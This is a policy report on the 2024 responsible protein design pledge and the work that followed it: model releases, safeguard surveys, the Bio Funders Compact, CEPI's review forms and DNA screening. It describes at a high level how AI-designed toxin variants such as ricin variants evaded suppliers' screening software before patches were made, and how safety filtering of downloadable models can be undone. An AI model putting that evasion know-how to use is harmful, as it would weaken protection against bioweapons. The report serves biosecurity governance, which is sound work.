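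Some supporters have more control over the dangerous steps than most signatories do. Emily Leproust is from Twist Bioscience, which makes DNA to order. James Diggans is listed under the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the DNA suppliers' group, and Kevin Flyangolts under Aclid, which makes screening software. If these organisations stopped screening, the protein designers' promise to buy only from careful suppliers would offer much less protection. But Leproust's endorsement does not bind Twist, whose screening commitments come from the suppliers' own protocol.

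The pledge contains no commitment for companies that host AI models. Katie Link is listed under Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models for anyone to download. The signatories promise to consider limiting the release of a risky model they have built, but a hosting company could also decline to carry such a model, whoever built it.

### Why people signed

Most of the names are listed without an explanation, and the few public explanations differ. Baker called the pledge "a crucial step for the scientific community" and said scientists had to minimise the chance of anyone misusing their tools. Alexander Rives, one of the two drafters who signed, wrote on the day of the launch that scientific openness would be critical for the field to progress (post reproduced by DailyAI, 2024).

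LeCun's post, which DailyAI also reproduced, began with the word "Signed", though the organisers count him only as a supporter. He thought it was a good idea to "regulate and control the protein synthesis machines and firmware, not the AI research itself", and said he had promoted this at the British government's AI Safety Summit.

LeCun's reading is selective, since two of the ten commitments deal with evaluating software, but it has some basis. The pledge describes DNA manufacture as a key checkpoint and warns against using safety as an excuse to limit open science. Someone who wants governments to leave AI research alone can easily endorse both points.

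The supporters also include people who favor mandatory rules for biological models, such as Anita Cicero and Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Later in 2024, both joined Bloomfield and other co-authors in calling for compulsory evaluation of the most advanced biological models. They presumably saw the pledge as a start, whereas LeCun seems to have liked it partly because it directed regulation elsewhere. The 48 supporters therefore did not all want the same policy, and the signatories probably didn't either.

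### Google DeepMind's late and partial appearance

Google DeepMind, which had used AlphaFold to predict the structures of more than 200 million proteins, was the most conspicuous absence at the launch. GeekWire noticed that none of the company's researchers were among the early signatories and asked the company about it. A spokesperson replied that Google DeepMind was committed to safe development in line with Google's AI principles and had consulted outside experts before releasing AlphaFold, but did not say why its researchers had not signed or whether anyone had discouraged them.

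Two months later the company described its approach in more detail. *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (Griffin, Howard and colleagues, 2024) lists an ethics and safety assessment, a review by an internal council, and consultations with more than 50 experts during AlphaFold's development. It also says that Google DeepMind contributes to the Frontier Model Forum and to a forum on AI and biology that NTI had proposed. Much of this resembles what the pledge's signatories promise, particularly the assessment before release and the discussions with officials, but the paper does not mention the pledge.

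One possible reason is that some researchers thought a pledge about protein design was meant for other people. Griffin and colleagues write that AlphaFold is not a "biodesign tool" and needs a distinct biosecurity approach, because it predicts structures and cannot be used to design a new protein. Researchers who saw their work that way could still have signed, since Haydon had invited developers of structure prediction as well as design.

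The pledge's stance on openness may also have been a difficulty for Google DeepMind, which was about to publish AlphaFold 3 without its code or weights. Company lawyers could have seen that as a problem. This is conjecture, and later signatures count somewhat against it. By April 2025, two Google DeepMind researchers, Lucy Colwell and Vinicius Zambaldi, were on the list of signatories. According to Wheeler's review, Zambaldi was first author of the work on AlphaProteo, the company's restricted design tool, so working on such a tool evidently did not prevent a scientist from signing.

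The two signatures do not mean that Google DeepMind joined as a company. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, whose work on AlphaFold2 earned them a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize with Baker, are on neither list, although Jumper is one of Griffin's co-authors. No one on either list gives an affiliation with Isomorphic Labs, the sister company that helped develop AlphaFold 3. Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs have continued to set out their position under their own names, most recently in *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026).

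### OpenAI and Anthropic

Nobody on either list gives OpenAI or Anthropic as an employer. Neither company appears to have explained this, and they may not have been asked. The simplest explanation is that both are known mainly for general-purpose models, while signing was meant for people who develop specialised biological ones. In March 2024, few people at either company would have been developing protein design software.

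That explanation does not apply to the supporters' list, which was open to anyone and included people from Meta and Hugging Face. Perhaps staff at OpenAI and Anthropic felt that their companies' promises already covered the subject. Both companies made voluntary AI commitments to the White House in July 2023, along with Amazon, Google, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft, and Griffin and colleagues note that those commitments mentioned biosecurity. But two Microsoft scientists signed the protein designers' pledge even though their company had made the same commitments.

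In June 2026 the chief executives of both companies, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, signed an open letter on AI-assisted bioweapons, as did Hassabis, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei Agree for Once, Sign Letter Against AI-Assisted Bioweapons*. The gap therefore should not be read as indifference to biological risk. The signers urged Congress to make companies that sell synthetic genetic material keep records of their orders and exactly what they sold, Fortune (2026) reported. Those duties would fall on the suppliers, so an AI executive could support them without promising anything about the company's own models.

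The absence of these companies' staff matters more now than in 2024, because the signatories have no say over the AI agents that people can connect to their tools. The people who do have a say work mostly at companies with no staff on the list or, in Google DeepMind's case, very few.

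## What tool developers did after the pledge

The organisers of the protein design pledge do not collect reports from signatories, so outsiders have to judge its effect from what developers have done publicly since March 2024: the meetings they held, the safety research they published and the protections they put on new software. Some of this work fits the commitments closely. Much of it would probably have happened anyway, and the best example had already begun when the pledge came out.

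### Meetings and recommendations

In commitment 7, signatories promised to hold regular meetings with regulators and others, but the drafters named no one to organize them. Rosetta Commons and CEPI took on some of that work. Rosetta Commons held a biosecurity roundtable at its summer conference in August 2024 and a workshop in Copenhagen that November, and drew on both for its advice to a US standards agency (Rosetta Commons, 2025). On 10 January 2025, Rosetta Commons and CEPI ran the Responsible Biodesign Workshop in Washington, with the funder Sentinel Bio and the Open Molecular Software Foundation as partners.

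The evening before the workshop, the organisers held a reception with introductory talks for policy specialists. Michael Chungyoun, a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins, presented DL4Proteins, a free set of lessons for people who lack the training or computing power to use the newest protein models. Promoting wider use of the tools fit the aims of the pledge's drafters, who wanted openness as well as safety. The workshop began with a presentation of the pledge, according to Rosetta Commons. Speakers then covered the biosecurity landscape, how design tools can help prepare for pandemics, regulation of the step from digital design to physical material, and how to carry out the commitments.

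Five months later, Rivera, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, recommended actions for scientists, policy specialists and funders. They called for DNA screening that can cope with AI-designed sequences, an assessment of the risks and benefits of biomolecular design, and lasting forums where scientists and policy specialists can talk. Five of the twelve authors had helped draft the pledge.

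The call for an assessment is slightly awkward because signatories had already promised, in March 2024, to evaluate their own software. Fifteen months later, some of the people who wrote that promise were still asking the field to work out which capabilities carried which risks. The pledge did allow for this, since signatories also agreed in Commitment 6 to develop better methods.

Meetings are among the easiest promises to keep, because attending one doesn't require anyone to delay a paper or withhold a model, but they can lead to further work. GCBR Organization Updates (2025), a newsletter on catastrophic biological risks, reports that CEPI announced a further collaboration with Sentinel Bio that September to build biosecurity into CEPI's AI system for pandemic preparedness. CEPI wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of a new disease appearing, so it has a practical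 reason to keep design tools both safe and available.

### A test of the screening software

The most substantial work that fits commitment 4, the promise to support better DNA screening, came from Microsoft and its partners. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether open-source design software could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that DNA suppliers' screening tools would miss. They generated thousands of variants of known toxins, including ricin, and ran them through the kind of software suppliers use to check orders.

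The tools did not reliably detect the variants, and thousands passed. The team then developed patches that greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to work like the original protein. Microsoft says suppliers around the world have adopted the patches.

The team did the whole study on computers and made none of the proteins, so a variant that passed the screen was only a possible toxin and might have done nothing in a laboratory. That makes the first result somewhat less alarming than it sounds. The repair greatly improved detection but did not make it complete, and the team could test it only against the design software that existed at the time.

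The researchers worked in confidence for ten months before the patches were ready. They borrowed the practice from computer security, where people who find a serious flaw commonly keep it quiet until it is fixed. They published in *Science* in October 2025, about two years after the project began.

Twelve people contributed, from eight organisations listed on the web page of Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project*. Eric Horvitz, who led the work on disclosure, signed the protein design pledge. James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience and Kevin Flyangolts of the screening company Aclid are on its list of supporters. Wittmann and colleagues needed expertise in both protein design and screening, since people who design proteins don't usually run screening systems. In this case the supporters, who had promised nothing under the pledge, did as much to advance commitment 4 as any signatory.

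Horvitz dates the study's start to late 2023, when he and his colleagues were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity, so the pledge cannot have prompted it. They had found the problem before anyone signed, though the commitment may have encouraged them to finish or helped them recruit partners. The study is still a useful example of what keeping commitment 4 can involve. Few academic laboratories could do the same, because the work took two years and required competing companies to cooperate.

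### Publishing the study without publishing everything

The team then had to decide how much to reveal, and Microsoft consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full transparency so that other scientists could reproduce the work and build on it, while others urged restraint.

The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reported that *Science* turned down the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Horvitz was not surprised, because he and his colleagues were trying to prevent the wrong people from reproducing it. The solution was the tiered access system run by the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science. A researcher who wants the restricted data or code gives a name, affiliation and intended use, and an expert committee decides whether to grant access.

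Microsoft paid an endowment so that the non-profit can run the scheme indefinitely. Under the terms, the non-profit can declassify material once the danger has passed, and another trusted organisation would take over if the non-profit closed. As far as Microsoft knows, no leading journal had formally accepted such an arrangement before.

This is a useful precedent for the pledge, whose signatories agree to restrict risky systems but get no help doing so. The journal relaxed its usual rules so that authors could publish safely, but still required that somebody be able to reproduce the paper's results. But the arrangement relied on a rich company's endowment, and a university group with a similar finding would need a funder or a journal to pay for the committee's time.

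### Two releases: ESM3 and Evo 2

Commitment 5, on evaluating software and dealing with its risks, matters most when a team with a powerful model must decide what to publish. ESM3 and Evo 2 are good cases because both came from teams that included signatories, and both are foundation models, which other scientists can adapt for many purposes. ESM3 is a protein model built by EvolutionaryScale, a company co-founded by Alexander Rives, who had helped draft the pledge and signed it. Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute and Stanford University, has 40 billion parameters, which makes it one of the largest models built for biology.

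The developers of ESM3 and Evo 2 left certain sequences from viruses and other pathogens out of the training data, according to *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a February 2026 survey by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. They did this because a model should be less capable with sequences it has never seen. For ESM3, Epoch describes this filtering for the version whose weights EvolutionaryScale published. Evo 2's developers also assessed the model's risks and tested it for dangerous capabilities before they released its weights.

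These releases were careful by the field's standards. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025), an earlier survey for Epoch AI, found that the most capable models, such as ESM3 and AlphaFold 3, tended to have more safeguards than others. But both teams relied on filtering for models that anyone can download and alter. Within weeks of the first Evo's release, there had already been a version to which the original precaution no longer applied. Epoch AI warns against treating a safeguard as evidence that a model cannot be used for harm.

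Filtering also makes a model less useful to scientists who want detailed information about a virus from it, such as those working on a vaccine. Participants at a 2025 meeting on biotechnology governance used Evo 2 as an example of the tension between open science and the risk of misuse, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*.

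It is hard to attribute either decision to the pledge. Epoch recorded what the teams did but did not ask why. The developers of the first Evo model, released shortly before the pledge, had also left out some viral genomes, so the practice did not depend on the pledge. Rives was helping to write the pledge around the time his company was building ESM3, and the same views may have motivated both.

The Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, a research organisation, has since acquired EvolutionaryScale, according to *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026). Rives's signature did not transfer to the Biohub, so the Biohub can change how it releases the models without breaking the pledge.

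The signatories have continued to favour openness. In December 2025, David Baker's institute released RFdiffusion3 as open-source software. The model handles tasks that used to need several specialised models and runs about ten times faster than its predecessor.

### How rare safeguards are

Most developers take fewer precautions than the ESM3 and Evo 2 teams did. Villalobos and Atanasov surveyed more than 360 models, giving priority to recent ones at the frontier of capability, size or scientific impact, and found that fewer than 3% had any safeguard. They counted a model as having a safeguard if its developers had filtered the training data, evaluated its risks, restricted access or made it refuse some requests. Bengio and colleagues cite a nearly identical figure, 3% of 375 biological tools, which probably comes from this survey.

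The sample was weighted towards prominent models, and the most capable models tended to have more protection, so a random sample of biological software might well have given a lower figure.

The 2026 survey is larger and covers models released since September 2024, half a year after the pledge. Epoch AI searched academic databases, found roughly 34,000 candidate papers, and used language models to discard the irrelevant ones and extract details from the rest. That left 1,196 biological models. Researchers reviewed 72 notable ones by hand and also checked every case in which the language models had reported a safeguard. Of the 1,196 models, 3.2% had a safeguard.

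Much of even that low figure comes from chatbots, because Epoch included frontier language models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and nearly all of these models have safeguards. The approximate counts below are calculated from Epoch's percentages.

| Documented practice | Frontier language models (about 22) | All other models (about 1,174) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before release | 18 | 12 |
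| Risk-related tests before release | 19 | 9 |
| Any safeguard | 21 | 17 |

The right-hand column is the one relevant to the pledge. Developers reported tests for dangerous capabilities for about nine of the more specialised models and documented a risk assessment for about a dozen. The pledge's 186 signatories, as of April 2025, had promised to evaluate their software continuously. Even if signatories built all the models with reported tests, most signatories who released a tool in this period seem to have published nothing about testing it.

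The developers may have tested their tools without publishing the results, which the pledge allows. They may also have judged that a tool for designing industrial enzymes needed no formal test, which would be reasonable for many tools. Epoch's method could also have missed some cases. Its researchers checked the safeguards that the software found, which removes false positives, but for most models nobody looked for safeguards that the software had missed. They also excluded papers that they would have had to buy individually.

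The two surveys cannot show whether the pledge worked, because both include many developers who never signed and neither compares signatories with other developers. The small difference between "fewer than 3%" and 3.2% is not evidence of progress, since Epoch added chatbots to the second sample and stopped counting risk evaluations as safeguards. Because the list of signatories is public, a researcher could match it against the developers of the models in Epoch's database and see whether signatories test their software more often. Even a clear difference would not show that signing caused it, since more careful developers may have been more likely to sign.

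The specialised models also had different kinds of safeguard from chatbots. Companies that run chatbots mostly check requests and answers during use, but only about one of the 17 specialised models with safeguards had a filter of that kind. Most of the 17 had some form of safety training added after the main training, and about a third had filtered training data. One likely reason for the difference is that a company can keep adjusting a service it runs, whereas a laboratory that publishes its model gives up control of it. Fewer than 4% of all the specialised models were available only through a service the developer could supervise.

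### Thirteen tools rated red

Many tools without safeguards may not need any. Researchers at RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, tried to identify the ones that do. In their Global Risk Index, 23% of the highest-performing tools had high misuse potential, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Both figures are widely quoted.

*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) started with 1,131 tools, of which 890 came from the scientific literature, 196 from expert suggestions and 45 from a targeted search. It shortlisted 367 that might have frontier capabilities, then selected 57 finalists, aiming for a mixture of tasks, types of software and capabilities relevant to misuse. The finalists covered eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of pathogens' properties.

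The researchers rated each finalist on what it could contribute to misuse and on how mature and available it was, then combined the ratings into a single score. They rated 13 tools red, the level at which they recommend action, and 15 amber, which RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes as needing case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action.

Thirteen of the 57 tools (23%) were rated red, and eight of those 13 (61.5%) were open source. One tool more or less would have moved the second figure by almost eight percentage points. Neither percentage applies to biological tools in general, because the researchers picked the 57 for their advanced and varied capabilities. Availability counted towards the score, which is sensible because people can misuse only the tools they can get. But an open tool could therefore rank higher than an equally capable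 closed one, which partly explains why so many of the red tools were open source.

Even with those cautions, the finding that eight tools at the highest level of concern are openly available is serious, and it bears directly on commitment 5. If the ratings are right, the developers released each of those tools without resolving a risk that outside experts consider meaningful. This does not show that any signatory broke the pledge, because the developers may never have signed it, may have published before March 2024, or may disagree with the experts.

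The ratings will also become outdated as new tools appear. Most of the finalists had appeared within 18 months of the research. RAND is developing an observatory to keep the index up to date, with summaries for the public and more detailed assessments for trusted governments. It also plans a calculator that will estimate a model's risk and suggest safeguards, based on the model's characteristics and the developer's release plans. RAND says the result will not be a safety certificate. The calculator could still help a small laboratory that wants to keep commitment 5 but has no biosecurity specialist.

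### What developers disclose

Commitment 9 asks signatories to communicate the risks of their work as well as the benefits. The *Biosecurity Statements Repository* collects some of what developers have said. Two volunteers put it together after reading a list of suggested biosecurity projects, and in October 2025 they described it as a first draft with 10 to 20 examples. It includes a summary for each tool and the developers' exact words, so that others who are unsure how to discuss dual-use risk can see examples.

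AlphaFold 3 has one of the fuller records. According to its entry, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs took four of the eight kinds of action that the volunteers looked for: they acknowledged dual-use risk, engaged experts, evaluated the model for that risk and consulted the wider community. The entry does not list another of the eight, publishing evaluation methods or results, and does not include the evaluation's findings. Users could access the model for free on a secure server after logging in.

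The volunteers also classify AlphaFold 3 partly as a protein design tool. Its developers reject that label, and no one has the authority to settle the question.

Entries in the *Biosecurity Statements Repository* are based on developers' own accounts, which the volunteers sorted without checking whether the work had been done well. Outsiders can do little more when disclosure is voluntary. Critics can quote and question a statement, but most developers of biological tools have not provided one.

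### Whether someone else should check

Bloomfield and colleagues argued for compulsory review in August 2024, before any of these surveys appeared. They called voluntary commitments "meaningful and important" but said these "cannot stand alone". Three of them had worked in the field themselves, as co-authors of the paper on the first Evo.

Under their proposal, a US agency would examine only a small class of advanced biological models before release. It would presume openness and impose restrictions only if the results justified them. Officials would decide in advance which test results counted as dangerous. Because a realistic test could itself be hazardous, evaluators could use harmless substitutes, such as checking whether an automated system can make a benign virus. The rules would cover both companies and universities, regardless of who funded the research.

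Bloomfield and colleagues strongly supported a legal duty to screen DNA orders, but they also wanted checks on the most capable models because they thought a determined person might still evade screening. They disagreed with Baker, Church and others, who held that controlling DNA manufacture is enough because a digital design harms nobody. The Microsoft study, published a year later, partly supports Bloomfield and colleagues. AI design tools exposed a serious gap in screening software, but cooperation between the two fields then closed much of it without any new law.

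The usual reply is that most biological tools pose little risk and that openness brings large benefits. There is good evidence for both claims. The RAND researchers picked their finalists for their advanced capabilities, yet saw no need for immediate action on about half of them. Teran reports that biological foundation models still perform poorly on cases unlike their training data, particularly when predicting the effects of viral mutations. About one in five models in Epoch's 2026 survey is adapted from an earlier model, and 58 of them build on a single family of protein models, ESM-2, which scientists could hardly have done if its developers had not shared it. Open-source design software also made it easier for Wittmann and colleagues to find the weakness in screening, although the same software is available to people who intend harm.

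Bloomfield and colleagues accept most of this. They wrote that current models probably could not contribute much to creating a pandemic pathogen, and that trying to control a vast range of AI research would do more harm than good. The remaining dispute is over whether developers alone should decide about releasing the few models that might be dangerous. The reply is much weaker on that question. The fact that most tools are harmless is a reason to keep the list for review short, but it doesn't settle what to do about the tools on it.

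Drawing up the list is the difficult part. Bloomfield and colleagues proposed two ways for a model to qualify. The first was training on very large amounts of biological data with very large computing resources, for which they suggested a threshold of more than 10²⁶ operations, taken from a US executive order of the time. The second was training with less computing but on especially sensitive data that few people can obtain. Epoch AI found that the biological models whose computing it could estimate had used between 10¹⁷ and 10²⁴ operations. A year and a half after the proposal, the largest of these had therefore used only about a hundredth of the computing needed to qualify the first way.

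A rule based mainly on that figure would not have required a review of any tool, including any of the 13 red tools that fell within Epoch's range. A rule based on sensitive data is more promising, and so is RAND's approach of assessing what each tool can do. But RAND's approach requires expert judgement on every tool, including new ones as they appear.

Bloomfield and colleagues thought the United States was a good place to start regulating because 58% of the publications in their sample had an American author, as did 18 of the 20 models trained with the most computing. The RAND researchers later traced their 57 finalists to 24 countries, and all 1,131 tools to 76. An American law would have reached many of the biggest models but missed many capable small ones. The pledge has signatories in more than 20 countries, an advantage of asking individuals to sign, though this helps only to the extent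 that they keep their promises.

Both approaches also require agreement on how much risk is too much. Experts whom Teran interviewed in early 2026 complained that the field had produced many evaluations without first setting any red lines, so nobody could use the results to make decisions. Protein designers also had no agreed limit at the end of 2024. A government reviewer with a worrying test result would face the same problem as a laboratory, though the reviewer would not have a paper to publish.

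Some of the most capable models may escape both kinds of check. Isomorphic Labs and Nabla, another company, do not give outsiders access to their latest models, perhaps as much for commercial reasons as to prevent misuse. A review triggered by release would not cover a model that its owner never releases, and the pledge's advice on limiting access would change little because these companies already limit it. Teran notes that keeping such models private may prevent some misuse, but it also leaves outsiders, including governments, knowing less about what the models can do.

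## Research charities and the Bio Funders Compact

A scientist who signs the protein design pledge makes a promise about her own conduct. A funder can also influence other people's conduct by refusing to fund a project or attaching conditions to a grant. A university that accepts the grant is bound by contract to meet those conditions, even if nobody there has signed a pledge.

Funders also have the advantage of seeing a project before it starts, when the plan is still easy to change, whereas a journal editor usually sees it after the researchers have built the model. Well before the current AI design tools existed, NTI (2018) proposed that researchers identify risks while designing their experiments and explain in the funding proposal how they would reduce them. An explicit procedure would then determine whether the benefits justified the remaining risk.

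### What the funders agree to do

NTI and CEPI launched the Bio Funders Compact in June 2024 at a health security conference in Sydney. Its five commitments cover both biosafety (protection against accidents) and biosecurity (protection against deliberate misuse).

The first commitment is to review proposals for both kinds of risk before funding them. In NTI's example, qualified staff examine research that involves, or could generate, highly transmissible and virulent agents. They consider the planned precautions, the researchers' training and the laboratory's facilities. They also compare the project with safer ways of answering the same question, and with not funding it.

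The second commitment is to check, after awarding a grant, that researchers follow good practice. Under the third, each funder writes an implementation plan suited to its own mission, and under the fourth, it names a person or team to oversee the reviews. The fifth is to share good practice with other funders, which can include sharing records of research they decided not to support.

The implementation plans can let outsiders check a funder's progress. CEPI's *Biosecurity Strategy Implementation Plan* (2025) set a deadline of the third quarter of 2025 for publishing a biosecurity policy. The policy came out in early 2026. Outsiders know it was late only because CEPI published its plan, which the compact does not require it to do.

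The compact's section "Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance" lists clauses that funders can put in their grant agreements. Researchers would have to follow local safety rules, report accidents and near misses, and tell the funder if a change of plan created new risks. The funder could review data and publications before they became public, and it could suspend or end the grant after a major violation. The section also covers monitoring through site inspections, audits of laboratory procedures, and periodic reviews of research plans and training records.

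These are stronger tools than anything in the protein design pledge. But they are only examples, so a funder can sign the compact without adopting any particular one. They also deal only with the researcher's compliance, and nobody inspects the funder. Records of refused or altered proposals would be the best evidence that the reviews make a difference, but NTI's accounts of the two meetings of funders held so far contain no such figures.

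### Three signatories

NTI listed three signatories in August 2026: Richard Hatchett for CEPI, Andrew Nerlinger for the Global Health Security Fund and Claire Qureshi for Sentinel Bio. All three organisations were founding signatories in June 2024, although Sentinel Bio had not yet opened at the time, according to NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact to Integrate Biosecurity into Life Science Research Funding* (2024). The list gives no signing dates, but Hatchett said at the launch that he had signed that week. The 2024 announcement also seems to include NTI among the founding signatories, but NTI is not on its own list.

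Each of the three signed on behalf of an organisation. Qureshi endorsed the protein design pledge only as an individual supporter, but her signature on the Compact commits Sentinel Bio.

NTI's *How Funders Can Make Life Science Research Safer and Faster*, published in 2026, calls the compact "a growing coalition", but the list still has only its three original names. CEPI's plan included continuing to urge other funders to sign. Several large organisations took part in discussions at the first Bio Funders Forum on 29 October 2024. According to NTI, they included the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, the Kavli Foundation, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), CARB-X (which funds work on drug-resistant bacteria) and the US drug industry's trade association. None of them is on the list, and neither are Wellcome, the Gates Foundation or the US National Institutes of Health.

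A funder that hasn't signed may still review proposals carefully. At the second forum, held online on 9 May 2025, funders described how they already included safety and security in their decisions, according to NTI's *Biological Research Funders Prioritize Stronger Biosecurity and Biosafety Practices*. But NTI believes many funders do no rigorous biosecurity review, and private ones often have few safeguards or none.

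Signing is probably harder for an institution than for an individual. A foundation with a large portfolio would need staff to review proposals and follow up on grants, and lawyers to approve new contract terms. Three funders have signed in more than two years, which suggests that the protein designers gained a lot by asking individuals instead.

### How far the compact reaches AI design tools

None of the five commitments mentions AI, but the compact's introduction describes AI as accelerating progress in biology. The compact's example of a pre-funding review also includes "in silico" (computer-based) research that could have harmful applications once someone turned a digital design into physical material. A proposal to train a protein design model can therefore come under review.

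Read strictly, though, the example covers only research that could lead to highly transmissible and virulent agents. A model that might help design a toxin would fall outside it, because toxins do not spread from person to person. A funder could still choose to review a proposal for such a model, but it could also skip the review and claim to have followed the example.

NTI's later guidance for funders, *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity & Biosafety Risks* (2026), leaves a larger gap. It uses a quick screening to separate low-risk proposals from those that need a detailed assessment, and a final step deals with precautions. The first screening question is whether the research takes place entirely on computers. If so, the funder must turn to other guidelines, because NTI was still developing its advice on such work. The guidance also excludes AI-enabled design that could lead to physical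 organisms or sequences, for which NTI says a separate framework is forthcoming.

The exclusion matters because the guidance is demanding where it applies. For research with agents that could cause widespread harm, applicants must show that they would work safely and have minimised the remaining risk. They must also show that substantial public health benefits are likely in the near term, that they have a plausible plan for sharing those benefits fairly around the world, and that no safer research could achieve the same ends. These conditions would be much harder for a protein designer to meet than those in the pledge.

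NTI may have been right to leave AI out until it had suitable questions, because a reviewer learns little about a protein model by asking about ventilation and protective clothing. But a funder that signed the compact and relied on this guidance would have no agreed method for reviewing the tools that the protein designers' pledge covers.

### One grant, from application to final report

CEPI has gone further and written its own form for AI projects, the template in *AI tool risk identification* (2026). For example, a university laboratory might ask CEPI to fund the training of a model that designs stable vaccine antigens for a family of viruses. The team would use the form to describe the model, its developer and its intended use. It would also state whether laboratory work will follow, and whether that work is likely to produce a virus with enhanced epidemic or pandemic potential.

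The team then scores its own project from 1 to 4 on how much the model could help an expert cause harm, how far it could lower the barrier for a non-expert, and how independently it operates. A fourth score, from 1 to 5, compares the benefits with the risks. The team also describes its safeguards, such as filtering the training data or having outsiders test the model, and says whether the proposal includes work on safety testing.

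The team wants to publish the weights so that poorer laboratories can use the model. The pledge presumes openness, but on CEPI's form, applicants who plan to make a tool fully open source have to justify it. Wider access is a strong argument with CEPI, which treats fair access to vaccines and research tools as part of its mission.

CEPI's biosecurity staff and scientists review the answers. They can ask for more information, reject the proposal, send it for further evaluation within CEPI, approve it in principle with extra oversight, or accept it as it stands. If they approve it in principle, CEPI can require managed access or testing of the model by outside specialists before release, and may pay for the extra work.

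The laboratory also completes a wider self-assessment from CEPI (2026) covering nine requirements. It signs a statement that it uses a suitable DNA supplier, or tells CEPI if none is available. This resembles the protein designers' promise to buy only from suppliers that screen, but the laboratory makes the statement to its funder. Shallcross and Hebbeler's *Strengthening biosecurity and biosafety oversight* describes the underlying policy as covering synthesis equipment as well as services, so it may also apply to benchtop DNA synthesisers. The form mentions only services.

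During the project, the team regularly updates a register of risks and reports to a joint monitoring group. The lead scientist has agreed to tell CEPI "as soon as reasonably possible" if the model turns out to have a worrying capability that nobody predicted. Signatories to the pledge promise to deal with such a discovery, but they don't have to tell anyone in particular.

CEPI's AI form has no separate section for the end of a grant. With clauses like those the compact recommends, CEPI could compare the final report with the original application, ask for the results of the promised tests, and review the paper and data before publication. It would be wise to do this before the last payment, because afterward CEPI's main leverage would be the team's hope of another award and any contract terms that outlast the grant.

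The form also has weaknesses. Applicants score their own projects and have a reason to choose low numbers because they want the money. No total score triggers a particular decision. In the final table, a project scores 5 if it includes laboratory work and 1 if it doesn't, although a purely computational project could end with a risky model on the internet. CEPI's reviewers can correct for these problems if they notice them. The form may also change, because in April 2026 CEPI still listed an AI risk template among the documents it was developing.

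The form usefully covers general-purpose language models, biological tools, software that connects the two, and AI agents, so CEPI can ask about a combined system in one application.

### What else the charities pay for

CEPI set up a biosecurity team in August 2023, and Canada's foreign ministry has supported the wider programme. CEPI pays for some emerging leaders from poorer countries to attend biosecurity events, and its plan for 2026 includes grants for up to ten trial projects on safer research methods.

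CEPI also funds AI research. For example, it is contributing up to $1 million to a project that combines AI tools with expert judgement to rank viral threats, according to Boston University's *Virus Intelligence & Strategic Threat Assessment*. The rankings will be public and should help CEPI decide which vaccines to prepare in advance.

CEPI's most ambitious AI project is the Pandemic Preparedness Engine, a planned platform on which AI agents would help with tasks such as tracking pathogens, designing vaccines and preparing applications to regulators. CEPI and Sentinel Bio are developing the platform's biosecurity protections together. Carter and Olsen, in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, describe a managed access system with stricter checks for people who want to use riskier data or tools. CEPI has also engaged RAND to identify how someone might misuse the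 platform and which precautions should come first. Carter and Olsen say that these efforts build on the 2024 protein design pledge, which makes the platform one of the more direct attempts to put the pledge into practice.

Participants at a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026 warned that decisions about who counts as a trusted user must take account of local circumstances, and that the people overseeing those decisions must be representative. If the criteria favoured well-known universities, the platform could exclude the scientists closest to an outbreak.

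CEPI has a conflict of interest because it is building the platform, wants vaccines within 100 days of a new threat, and will help decide which safeguards are worth the delay. RAND's involvement helps, but CEPI doesn't have to follow its advice. The platform is at an early stage and has no results to judge yet.

Other charities support this work without signing the compact. Coefficient Giving, for instance, paid for NTI's guidance. Rosetta Commons reported that the reception before the January 2025 workshop on responsible biodesign took place at the Rockefeller Foundation. This support helps build shared methods but doesn't commit the donor to reviewing its own grants.

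### Where the money comes from

Charities have the most influence over academic groups that need their grants. A grant condition can also affect work that the charity doesn't fund, since a laboratory that changes its DNA supplier for one project may find it simpler to use the same supplier for everything. Conditions on releasing a model, however, usually apply only to the model that the grant supports.

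Only three funders have signed the compact, so a team that dislikes its terms can apply to many others. The compact's provision for sharing records of refused proposals could make this harder, but only among funders that take part. Some work also needs little money, and a researcher who adapts an existing open-weight model on borrowed computers may never apply for a grant.

Charities have less influence over companies that pay for their own research. EvolutionaryScale built ESM3 and Google DeepMind built AlphaProteo without grants that a charity could have withheld. Investors could require a biosecurity review before funding a company, and NTI has invited them to join the compact, but no major venture capital firm has signed. Governments fund a large share of academic biology and can attach conditions to their grants, but none has joined the compact either.

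## DNA suppliers: voluntary screening and the 2026 letter asking for a law

Many protein design teams depend on commercial DNA suppliers, so suppliers deal with people who have never signed a pledge, including those who use somebody else's open-weight model. Some suppliers have voluntarily screened orders for more than 20 years. In June 2026, executives from several DNA companies and the heads of the best-known AI companies asked Congress to make screening compulsory.

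### How suppliers came to share a protocol

In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* ordered a short piece of smallpox virus DNA to a house in London, after asking scientists how to make it as harmless as possible. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, think suppliers probably took the story as a warning of what real misuse would do to their industry. Suppliers also feared badly written laws. A 2004 US statute defined the smallpox virus so broadly that they worried filling an ordinary order could be a serious crime.

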